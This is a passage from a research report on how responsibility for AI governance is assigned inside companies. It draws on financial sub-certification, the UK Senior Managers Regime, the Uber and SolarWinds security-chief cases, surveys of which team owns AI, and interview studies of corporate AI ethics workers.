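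EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a Society for Corporate Governance survey of 102 companies, 92 percent of which used sub-certifications. Half had between 11 and 30 people sign each quarter, and one in four had more than 50. Finance staff signed in 96 percent of companies, legal staff in 83 percent and the heads of business units in 81 percent. Information technology and human resources staff each signed in 71 percent. The survey drew on the society's members, so companies with formal procedures are probably overrepresented. Still, although the requirement named only two people, staff across much of the organisation sign in most of the companies surveyed.

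It is less clear whether the work of finding errors spread with the signatures. About 44 percent of companies had no formal training for the people who signed, and only 3 percent had mandatory recurring training. In 44 percent, the process ran separately from the disclosure committee, the group that reviews what the company tells investors. Many respondents said that sub-certifications had rarely or never uncovered a concern. The accounts may have been sound, or managers may have fixed problems before signing. One respondent said the process prompted useful conversations and edits even when nobody raised a formal concern. But a company that collects 50 statements, offers no training and finds nothing looks much like the organizations Meyer and Rowan described, whose procedures leave daily work unchanged.

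Spreading signatures may also weaken responsibility. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warned companies early on that sub-certification might shift responsibility to someone else, or leave nobody sure who held it. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) tested a version of this concern. Participants considered a case in which a superior had committed fraud. In some versions the superior had also signed a sub-certification stating that there was no fraud, and in others nobody had asked for one.

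When the superior had signed, participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, which partly explained why they were less willing to report it. It made no difference whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its accounts. A superior's signature, even a dishonest one, seems to make subordinates think that the matter is someone else's responsibility. However, participants were describing what they would do in an imagined case, which is weaker evidence than what employees actually do.

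This history only partly fits the drift hypothesis. Responsibility on paper did follow sign-off, but the two people whose sign-off the law required had enough power to pass some of it down to their subordinates. A junior lawyer who must approve a chatbot has no subordinates, though she could similarly pass some responsibility to the engineers by demanding a written assurance from them.

### Senior managers with written responsibilities

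Britain took a different approach to its banks after the 2008 crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The resulting Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 and covered insurers by the end of 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to prevent failures in her area. Each firm keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. Regulators approve the senior managers. A wider certification regime covers other staff who could do significant harm, but the firm itself judges whether they are fit for the job.

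The regime identifies who runs an activity and makes that person answerable for it. In this report's terms, it is meant to make the assigned owner and the de facto owner the same person. It is therefore closer to the three lines model than to a release approval.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* in 2020. The evaluation drew on regulatory data, interviews, and surveys of supervisors and a sample of 140 firms. About 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, and 94 percent of the senior managers who took part agreed. Supervisors said they used the regime to establish who was responsible for new business risks.

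The PRA was asking firms it supervises about a regime it had helped to design, so their answers should carry limited weight. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, a sceptical article in a professional body's magazine, Reid pointed out that the survey reached fewer than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions. There was also no control group, and the PRA had little to compare the regime with because Britain had moved before most other countries.

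The harder data are less favourable to the regime. Firms must notify the PRA, the regulator, when staff breach its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, it received 16 such notices about senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 people approved for these roles, and 104 about certified staff, according to *PRA Report*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Either very few senior managers misbehaved or firms were reluctant to report them, and the PRA was not sure that this part of the regime was working as intended. It also could not show that the regime had made cuts to executives' pay larger or more frequent.

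Some of the people the PRA consulted saw a risk that firms would propose candidates who resembled earlier ones, to make regulatory approval easier. Opinion was divided on whether more guidance about senior managers' responsibilities would help, partly because it might discourage managers from using their own judgement. The PRA had already written guidance for risks such as algorithmic trading and crypto assets, but it wanted to use existing roles for new risks where possible and to avoid a growing list of special duties. By 2025 the government thought the regime too burdensome, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed to lighten it while keeping its overall effect. The regime has probably made it easier to say who is responsible for what inside a bank, but the evaluation did not settle whether banks take fewer bad risks as a result.

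### Facebook's privacy certifications

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, came closer to regulating how a technology company approves its products. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order and imposed a new one lasting 20 years. The new order requires the company to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and to record its decisions. Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. Anyone who certifies falsely can face civil or criminal penalties.

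The order also protected some of the signers. A new privacy committee of the board had to approve the compliance officers, and only that committee could remove them. An outside assessor would check the programme. A privacy officer under this order has a much stronger mandate than a responsible AI reviewer whose manager can overrule or dismiss her.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's business model and incentives in place. Facebook, later renamed Meta, put a great deal of work into privacy and said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. But in 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied, citing gaps that the assessor had found. Meta disputed this and later began automating much of its risk review. Because the FTC imposed the certificates, the committee, the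 assessor and the threat of further fines together, nobody can tell how much of the extra privacy work came from the signatures.

### The security chief who takes the blame

A company's chief information security officer is supposed to protect its systems, but engineers decide how to build the software, product managers decide when to ship it, and executives decide which weaknesses are worth paying to fix. When intruders get in, the security chief is the obvious person to blame. Two American cases made security chiefs fear that this blame could bring legal consequences for them personally.

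Joe Sullivan became Uber's security chief in 2015, while the FTC was investigating an earlier data breach at the company. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the agency, hackers told Uber that they had taken more data, which included records of 57 million passengers and drivers. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data, and Uber did not tell the FTC about the breach.

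Sullivan had informed the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and an Uber lawyer had worked on the agreements. Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed the breach in 2017 and dismissed Sullivan and the lawyer. Prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020. They gave the lawyer immunity in return for testimony and never charged Kalanick. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

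The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding the breach at Uber, not for failing to prevent it, and he had considerable control over how the company responded. Many security chiefs still saw the case as punishing a colleague for a breach he had not caused. It is better evidence of selective blame, since others knew about the payment and only Sullivan stood trial.

Tim Brown's case is closer to blame without control. He was head of security at SolarWinds, a software company. Russian intelligence had secretly altered its network management product, and up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version before the attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud and internal control failures. It alleged that the company had praised its own security while internal messages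 and presentations by Brown and his colleagues described serious weaknesses.

Brown had also signed sub-certifications about the company's security controls, and the SEC cited them in its complaint. The executives who relied on them when certifying the company's filings did not become defendants. Sub-certifications began as a way to protect senior executives, but in this case they became evidence against a less senior one who did not control the budget or the engineering teams.

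In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the suit. He rejected the SEC's argument that a law about internal accounting controls also covered cybersecurity. He let one main claim continue, about a security statement on the company's website. The statement described strong password and access controls, and he found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that Brown knew it was misleading. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims. Brown paid no penalty but was a defendant for two years.

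Security chiefs responded to these cases partly by asking for protection. In Proofpoint's *Voice of the CISO* survey (2024), 66 percent said they were worried about personal, financial or legal liability, and 72 percent said they would not join a company that did not offer directors' and officers' insurance or something similar. Both figures were higher than the year before. A survey published soon afterwards by the internet company Fastly found that 93 percent of organisations had changed their policies in response to concerns about security chiefs' liability, and 41 percent had given security chiefs a larger part in board-level decisions.

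Both companies sell security products and stand to gain when security chiefs are anxious. Neither survey shows that systems became safer. Insurance deals with what Power calls secondary risk and leaves the software unchanged, but a seat in board discussions might give the security chief some of the control that the role has lacked. If so, blame would have led to more authority, a possibility that the drift hypothesis, as stated, leaves out.

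### What carries over to AI

An audit partner signs against published accounting rules and auditing standards. If she misses something, the company may later have to correct its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that such corrections came on average 786 days after the start of the misstated period, so investors and regulators eventually get a fairly clear record of error. Someone who signs off on a chatbot has no agreed standard for how often it may give a dangerous dose, or for how many medicine questions a careful reviewer should test. The company will also probably replace the model several times within 786 days. Signers may therefore never learn that their work was poor, and after an accident they will struggle to prove that it was good.

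Reputation is therefore likely to discipline an AI approver less reliably than an auditor. Signers can protect themselves without a technical standard, so that response should carry over easily to AI. If a law required a chief executive to certify that a model was acceptably safe, she would probably ask the heads of research, security and legal to certify their parts first, and they would ask the people below them. Some laws and codes have begun to assign responsibility for AI to senior executives, so evidence of this may soon appear. Companies could limit the damage by having the signer be someone who can delay the release and pay for more testing, as the Senior Managers Regime attempts to do for banks.

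The SolarWinds case also suggests that outsiders could check one kind of claim without a settled standard for AI safety. The surviving part of the suit depended on whether the company's public statements matched what its security staff had written to one another, not on how secure a software company ought to be. In the same way, a court could compare a signed statement that a chatbot had passed its medicine tests with the test results, if the company had kept them.

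## What surveys say about which team is responsible

Sarbanes-Oxley and the Senior Managers Regime gave companies little choice about who was accountable for what. Most companies can still decide for themselves who is responsible for AI, and several organisations have surveyed them about their choices. The surveys mainly show who has been assigned responsibility, and they contain much less information about who does the work or takes the blame.

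### The main surveys

The consultancy McKinsey and the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions, or had expertise in them. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) presents the overall results, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the full breakdown by team. Twenty-one percent said information security had primary responsibility for AI governance, 19 percent named risk and compliance, and 17 percent named roles created specifically for AI governance. Data and analytics followed with 13 percent, engineering with 8, legal with 6, and internal audit or ethics with 5. Another 5 percent said no function was primarily responsible.

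The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) asked a similar question in spring 2024, and more than 670 people in 45 countries replied. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), published with the AI governance company Credo AI, puts privacy at 22 percent, the same as legal and compliance. IT had 17 percent, data governance 10, ethics and compliance 6, and security 5.

A much larger share of respondents named the security team in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). The alliance, an industry body, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025, and 53 percent said the security team took the lead in protecting AI systems. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

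Two other surveys looked at senior roles. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) reports a survey of senior managers at 351 organisations in six world regions, who were asked which AI governance roles existed, whom the most senior one reported to and how much authority it had. JD Supra's *The State of AI* summarises a 2026 survey of company leadership, in which 38.5 percent of organisations had a chief AI officer or an equivalent. Of the rest, 69.1 percent named the chief data officer or a similar office as responsible for AI.

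| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, winter 2025–26 | People working on AI governance, risk or investment, about 500 organisations | Primary responsibility for AI governance | Information security 21%, risk and compliance 19%, AI governance roles 17% |
| IAPP, spring 2024 | More than 670 people, mainly privacy professionals | Primary responsibility for AI governance | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17% |
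| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Lead team for protecting AI | Security 53% |
| Frimpong and Botchey, published 2026 | Senior managers in technology, data, risk and similar fields, 351 organisations | Reporting line of the top AI governance role | Not sure 28%, chief risk officer 17%, technology chief 11% |
| JD Supra, 2026 | Organisations of which 90% had a chief data officer | Leadership of AI | Chief data officer or similar 69% |

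The percentages for Frimpong and Botchey's survey are shares of the 282 organisations that answered the question.

### Whether people name their own team

The surveys asked different professions different questions, so the results don't necessarily show that each profession claims AI for itself. Security staff named security, privacy staff put privacy in joint first place, and companies with chief data officers said that those officers lead AI. But the Cloud Security Alliance asked who protects AI systems, and in most companies that would be the security team, whoever answered. It is harder to explain why 47 percent of respondents did not name the security team.

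The IAPP and McKinsey questions are similar enough to compare, although they offered different answer options. McKinsey's information security category, which covers cybersecurity, fraud and privacy, accounts for 21 percent. IAPP counted privacy and security separately, and together they account for 27 percent. Legal, risk, compliance, audit and ethics add up to 30 percent in McKinsey's data and at least 28 percent in IAPP's. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the difference in options. Privacy professionals may have overstated privacy's share somewhat, but more than three quarters of IAPP's respondents named a function other than privacy, or none.

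The surveys also differ on human resources, and this difference is harder to explain. None of IAPP's respondents said HR led AI governance, and almost none had a senior AI governance professional who reported to the head of HR. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, 30 of 282 organisations said their top AI governance role reported to an HR executive. Respondents favouring their own profession can't explain this, because the researchers recruited managers mainly from technology, data, risk and innovation. But the researchers counted training staff to use AI as part of AI governance, so their results may include a different kind of job.

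The choice of respondents has a clearer effect on whether companies appear to have any AI governance. In 2025 research by the British standards body BSI, only 24 percent of business leaders reported an AI governance programme, a figure that BSI (2026) repeats in its study of who is accountable for AI. In IAPP's survey a year earlier, 77 percent said that their organisation was working on AI governance. The figures don't contradict each other, because a company can be working on governance without having a programme. But IAPP surveyed people who work in governance, so its survey will have reached few companies that have none, and the same is true of McKinsey's. Both probably understate how often AI risk has no owner.

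A better test, which none of these surveys used, would be to ask the privacy lead, the security chief and a product manager at each company the same question and count how often they agreed.

### How 22 percent became 67 percent

According to IAPP, 22 percent of companies give their privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. A much higher figure, 67 percent, is often repeated. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, an interview with Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, attributes that figure to IAPP's research.

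The 67 percent figure in IAPP's results comes from a different question, which asked whether people were confident that their organisation could comply with the European Union's AI Act. Overall, 52 percent were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 67 percent of respondents whose privacy function led AI governance.

IAPP's one-page infographic prints this number beside the words "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". The phrase is from a list of groups with above-average confidence, but a reader who misses the list's introduction will think that two thirds of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility. AdExchanger's sentence has almost the same wording, so the mistake probably began with the infographic. Of the 671 respondents, no more than about 150 can have been in the privacy-led group, and about 100 of those were confident.

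The mistake was plausible because other IAPP figures are similar. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024) found that 63 percent of organisations had given their privacy function AI governance work. Its *Privacy Governance Report* (2024) found that 69 percent of chief privacy officers had taken on additional responsibility for AI governance. *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, by the privacy consultant Troester-Falk, cites a more recent 68 percent for privacy professionals generally. All three figures count people or teams with some responsibility. They would include a privacy office that added a few AI questions to its review form, even if the legal department led the work and another team tested the chatbot.

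Casovan told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but that privacy teams were clearly being drawn into AI governance. The figures support her second point, but they do not show that privacy teams usually end up in charge.

IAPP itself also read too much into the confidence figures. Confidence was highest where ethics and compliance led, at 74 percent, and was only 36 percent where IT led. IAPP concluded that privacy and ethics teams were better candidates than IT to lead AI governance. But organisations where IT led were less likely to use AI, and 46 percent of organisations that didn't use AI said the Act did not apply to them. People who gave that answer could not also count as confident, which would lower IT's figure however well it governed. The Act was not yet in force when IAPP ran the survey, so no inspection had tested anyone's confidence.

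### Dedicated roles and chief AI officers

The AI Index describes companies moving ownership of AI governance from data and analytics to dedicated AI governance roles. In a year, data and analytics fell from 17 to 13 percent of answers, while dedicated roles rose from 14 to 17 percent. The chapter's summary says these roles "grew 17%", but that figure is their share of answers, which rose by three percentage points. The text also omits the largest change in the chart, a rise in risk and compliance from 13 to 19 percent.

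It is uncertain how much of this change is real. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier wave, which had more than 750 respondents, and McKinsey does not say that the same companies answered both times. Even if both samples had been random, a difference of about four points could arise by chance in shares of this size. The growth in dedicated roles is within that range, but the growth in risk and compliance is not. The fall in the share of companies with no primary owner, from 9 to 5 percent, is also unlikely to be chance, because the margin for such small shares is only about three points. However, the shift toward risk and compliance could have occurred because the second sample included more risk managers.

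Chief AI officers are becoming more common, but estimates of their prevalence differ widely. In the leadership survey, the share of organisations with one was 38.5 percent, up from 33.1 percent a year earlier. Frimpong and Botchey's regional figures imply that 39 of their 351 organisations had one, or about 11 percent. The share ranged from none of the 32 organisations in Africa to 18 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. Nearly a third of the 351 organisations had between 50 and 249 employees, and companies that small seldom need another chief officer.

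A chief AI officer may not be responsible for AI risk. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, only 22 organisations said their most senior AI governance role was at executive level, fewer than said they had a chief AI officer. Some respondents may have answered inconsistently. Others may think the chief AI officer's job is to increase the company's use of AI, and that someone else governs it.

These trends give the drift hypothesis mixed support. Risk and compliance staff are more likely than data analysts to have sign-off authority, so the hypothesis roughly predicts a shift toward them, but their relevant expertise and the work added by new laws could also explain it. Dedicated roles are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a company that creates one has appointed an owner instead of letting responsibility fall to whoever signs off.

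The hypothesis also applies only to risks without a settled owner. Just 5 percent of McKinsey's respondents said that nobody was primarily responsible, but such risks could still be common. A company can have a head of AI governance who writes its policy and chairs its committee, while nobody is assigned to check what its chatbot tells people about painkillers.

### How teams came to be responsible

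BSI observes that accountability for AI tends to go to those who already have authority. This is the closest any of these organisations comes to stating the drift hypothesis, but authority is broader than sign-off. An executive with a large budget and the chief executive's support has authority whether or not she approves releases. BSI also describes AI moving from data scientists and innovation teams to chief executives, boards and risk committees, which fits the explanation based on power at least as well as the one based on approvals.

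The case studies of seven companies in IAPP's report suggest another way that a team becomes responsible for AI governance. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed as early as 2018 that more advanced analytics might raise legal problems. It brought in the IT department, the two wrote a set of AI principles in 2019, and AI governance has stayed with legal and data protection. IAPP comments that the first department to raise the issue with senior management became responsible for it. If this is common, teams have a reason not to raise problems they don't want to be responsible for.

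Mastercard's programme grew out of its privacy and data strategy teams, which had worked together on European data protection rules. These teams already reviewed how the company used data, and AI fitted into that process. IAPP reports that other organisations do the same on a smaller scale by adding AI questions to their existing privacy assessments. Responsibility might drift to privacy staff in this way, because once their form includes questions about AI, they have to read the answers, and engineers start treating them as the people to satisfy. But the work may go to them simply because everyone has to fill in the form, even if privacy staff cannot refuse a launch.

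Troester-Falk writes that privacy professionals often take on work that belongs to other teams, largely because nobody else has claimed it and executives look to them for an answer. In her view, privacy staff can rightly require bias tests before a high-risk system goes live, but data scientists should choose the measures and run the tests, and security should handle attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. But the right team may be overloaded or may not exist yet, so the work stays with privacy.

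Her account supports the first part of the drift hypothesis, that unowned work moves, and specifies which work. It gives less support to the idea that the work moves to people with sign-off authority. She says executives give it to privacy teams because privacy staff look competent at something similar, which is closer to the explanation based on expertise. Her article is an opinion piece drawn from professional experience and written for people who have received the work, not for the engineers or security staff who didn't take it. Interview studies have also found departments that decline responsibility when offered it.

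### Clear ownership and higher scores

McKinsey scores each organisation's responsible AI practices on a scale up to 4, where 2 means the organisation is still integrating them and 4 means a comprehensive programme is fully working. The average was 2.3. Organisations that gave responsibility to dedicated AI governance roles or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6, the highest of any group, while those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. McKinsey takes this as support for explicit ownership.

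The gap of 0.8 is between companies with no owner and the highest-scoring group, those that chose dedicated roles or audit and ethics teams, which made up about 22 percent of the sample. For the overall average to be 2.3, the companies that chose security, risk, data, legal or engineering must have averaged roughly 2.2. The typical gain from having a named owner is therefore closer to 0.4 than to 0.8. The group with no owner is also small, at 25 of the 500 organisations (5 percent).

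Part of the remaining gap comes from how the score is calculated. Its five components are governance, strategy, risk management, data and technology, and controls on AI agents. Deciding who is responsible tends to raise a company's governance score, and therefore its total, even if nothing else in the company changes.

Larger budgets could also explain why companies that put someone in charge of responsible AI score higher. McKinsey found significantly higher scores among organisations that invested $25 million or more in responsible AI. According to Stanford HAI, 41 percent of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend that much, while most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. A company that can afford a large programme can also afford a head of AI governance. Causation may also run the other way, since a company may build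 up its testing and training before appointing someone to manage it. In addition, many respondents were judging their own work.

Following companies over time would help, especially if some had appointed an owner for an unrelated reason, such as a merger. The closest substitute is the change between McKinsey's two survey waves. Fewer organisations lacked a primary owner in the second wave, and the average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but the share reporting an AI incident stayed at 8 percent. Among those that had incidents, the share rating their own response as excellent fell from 28 to 18 percent. This is weak evidence against the value of clear ownership, because only about 40 organisations in the second wave reported an incident, and companies with better governance may notice more of them. But the results give no sign that higher scores had yet come with less harm.

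### Whether the owner can stop a release

The McKinsey and IAPP questions do not distinguish between writing an AI policy, testing systems, and blocking a launch. A respondent at the chatbot company might truthfully name the responsible AI team, even though only legal can block the release.

IAPP's other results suggest that many named owners had limited authority and funding. Of the respondents who described obstacles to reporting on AI governance, 44 percent cited the lack of a clear mandate. Sixty-four percent considered the budget insufficient for their organisation's obligations and aims. About two thirds of the programmes led by privacy or legal teams had less than $100,000, which would not pay for many people to test a product. Even at Mastercard, where a council of senior leaders reviews potentially high-risk AI projects, IAPP describes the council and the core AI governance team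 as advising other departments.

Frimpong and Botchey asked organisations how much power their most senior AI governance role had. Of the 285 that answered, 58 (about one in five) said the role could approve or veto AI systems. Another 113 called it advisory but influential, 56 said it was limited to documentation and compliance, 39 described it as symbolic, and 19 were not sure.

These numbers are rough. The researchers found many of the organisations by searching for terms such as "responsible AI lead" and "AI governance committee", and asked recipients to pass the questionnaire on, so companies that advertise such roles were more likely to be included. The answers are also inconsistent. When the researchers grouped the 351 organisations by how developed their governance was, at least 131 had no formal AI governance role, so at most 220 had one, but 285 described how much authority the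 role had. Some respondents must have been describing an informal arrangement or guessing.

Still, the result is a reason not to treat the other surveys as evidence of who controls releases. If it is even roughly right, most companies with someone in charge of AI governance have not given that person a veto. Someone else decides whether the product ships, and the surveys do not identify who. They also provide limited evidence about the drift hypothesis, which concerns the relation between sign-off and responsibility, because most of them asked about only one of the two.

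A formal veto might not be enough to stop a launch. Allan McDonald refused to sign for the Challenger launch, and a colleague signed instead. To find out who can stop an AI product, a researcher would have to ask which approvals the last release needed, who gave them, and when one of those people last refused and was obeyed. One person answering a survey for a company of 20,000 is unlikely to know.

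## Interviews with the people who do AI ethics and safety work

Since 2019, researchers have interviewed people who do AI ethics work inside companies about how they came to do it and what happens when they object to a launch. Most of these people could not stop a release. Some had taken on the work because nobody else was doing it, and they depended on product managers to act on what they found. The interviews give the drift hypothesis little support, but they don't refute it either, because researchers have seldom interviewed the lawyers and privacy staff who hold sign-offs.

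### Ethics owners

In Silicon Valley, the "owner" of a project oversees it across a company's divisions without being solely responsible for it. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) uses the term "ethics owners" for employees who oversee ethics in this way. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Two were outspoken employees with no supervisory duties, and the others were team leaders or principals whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics. One of these leaders or principals, at a business software company, gave talks, wrote academic papers, ran workshops for ethics owners from other companies and reviewed her own company's products.

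Nearly all the ethics owners interviewed said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. The pressure followed scandals such as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's exploitation of Facebook users' data, and reports of racial bias in facial recognition. Companies had trouble deciding where to put the new staff, because legal, policy, safety, content moderation, research and product design teams already did similar work. It was often unclear whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive or to someone who dealt with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer. Ethics owners looked for work that the company could do but that no team was yet doing.

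Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in the technology industry limited what ethics owners could do.

- Meritocracy is the belief that talented people can handle any problem, including an ethical one. It leaves engineers to judge whether a possible harm is realistic, and it makes a failure look like one person's mistake.
- Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical fixes. It favours checklists and software that measures bias, which can give the impression that a product's ethics are finished.
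- Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market will reward the best products. Under it, an ethics practice must not hurt profits.

A senior research leader, describing a review without a sign-off, said in an interview that if a review is only an obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Making it compulsory would stop engineers from skipping it, but they might still think it pointless and do the minimum.

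Another interviewee said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from data science and engineering managers to boards, senior executives and chief lawyers. This interviewee pointed to the company's exposure to risk and to executives' personal liability in some countries. Those reasons fit the legal liability explanation better than the drift hypothesis, although both predict a move toward lawyers.

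*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf 2020), a longer follow-up report, lists six tensions in the job. An ethics owner's values may differ from the company's. It is easier to argue for limiting a harm than for doing users some good. What counts as standard practice depends on whether the company sells to consumers or to other businesses. The industry's usual metrics don't capture the work. Methods that suit one team are hard to apply across a whole company. The company has data about its users but little about anyone else its product affects. In the chatbot example, the company's records would show what the chatbot told a mother about a painkiller, but not what happened to the child she gave it to.

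Moss and Metcalf conclude that ethics owners work around these tensions, without resolving them, while protecting the company's profits. Some colleagues saw ethics owners as an annoyance. Others saw them as compliance staff, which might have helped if they had also had compliance staff's authority.

### Volunteers with other jobs

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on responsible AI and had close working ties to product, policy or legal teams. More than half worked on it alone, and 11 were volunteers who had other official jobs. One interviewee said that raising such a new subject led to the question "Whose job is this?" Another said that volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews.

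Organisations mostly acted when bad publicity forced them to. Some staff took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One collected screenshots of bad results from an algorithm and sent them to influential colleagues.

Rakova and colleagues also noticed that people described responsible AI in the language of their own profession. Project managers talked about product life cycles, and lawyers about governance guidelines. The drift hypothesis predicts that a team with sign-off authority will redefine a risk in its own terms. But if people without that authority do the same, redefinition alone can't show that the authority had any effect.

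Most of the interviewees hoped that companies would one day require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature. At a later workshop, Rakova and colleagues gave 13 groups a description of a typical AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The workshop also included academics and people from civil society, so it is weaker evidence than the interviews about what staff lacked.

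### Three barriers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how this work goes wrong. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four interviews were with machine learning workers who did not specialise in ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

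Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, several of whom were pleasantly surprised by how willing their colleagues were to help. But executives had not given the ethics workers the authority to require changes, and had not made reviews compulsory early in a product's development, so they had to rely on persuasion. One man made a point of finding out who had the most influence on each product team before he presented his results. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product.

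The first barrier was the launch schedule. Product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness test or a new dataset would need, and executives set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. A former engineer said that no vice president would back the ethics team if that interfered with someone's launch.

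Metrics were the second barrier. Companies judge teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics work seldom improves those numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw any evidence that strong. When ethics workers offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

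The third barrier was reorganisation. Many software companies rearrange their teams often because they believe it helps them adapt quickly. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his team had already tried. Ethics workers were especially vulnerable because their influence depended on personal relationships. When a product manager who had helped them moved to another division, they had to start again. Companies such as Twitter and Microsoft later closed some of their ethics teams, but a reorganisation could weaken a team without closing it and without anyone intending to harm it.

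Ali and colleagues conclude that these barriers shift risk onto individuals. One employee, who had started his company's AI ethics programme, left because he expected to discover a problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to act as a whistleblower, without any protections from the company. He said people in this position were often too junior to make such decisions. Other interviewees thought the danger was greater for women and people of colour, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

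Under the drift hypothesis, blame goes to the person who approved a release, whereas these ethics workers feared being punished for objecting to one. Both could happen at the same company, since a chief executive might push out an ethics worker for delaying a launch and later blame a lawyer for permitting it. However, the ethics workers mostly described fears, and the study has no count of how many lost a job or a promotion.

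Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each team had its own standards, that launches were reviewed, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in algorithms from his part of the company. The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to generalise from, but a team that product managers have not heard of is unlikely to be approving their launches.

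### How a mandate forms

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. One interviewee had belonged to a team with its own product managers, engineers and designers but, in that person's words, "no actual responsibility for any product". The team had to find other teams willing to work with it.

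Metcalf and colleagues found that a scandal, or the fear of one, often leads a company to create its first ethics job. Volunteers can also prompt a company to create a team by finding a problem. In several of the organisations Rakova and colleagues studied, management set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some had risked their careers to do it.

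A new team then needs support from both executives and product teams. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that her team would not have existed without some executive support, but that it needed more to get staff, time and compulsory reviews. Ethics workers also looked for product teams willing to work with them. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, these were often teams whose members had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. This must have skewed the work toward products whose makers were already careful.

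Ethics teams can also gain influence by adding their questions to a procedure that product teams already have to follow, such as a privacy review. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research on this "piggybacking". Mastercard's AI governance programme developed in a similar way.

Piggybacking is the best support for the drift hypothesis in these interviews, because it shows work moving toward an existing approval. However, the work moves because ethics workers deliberately put their questions on a form that engineers can't ignore, not because a risk has no owner and the approver is the only person left to take it. The interviews also don't establish who handles the answers. If privacy staff have to judge whether the chatbot's medical advice is safe, the work has moved to them, but if they pass the answers back, the ethics team still does that work and only relies on privacy's authority to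 get the answers.

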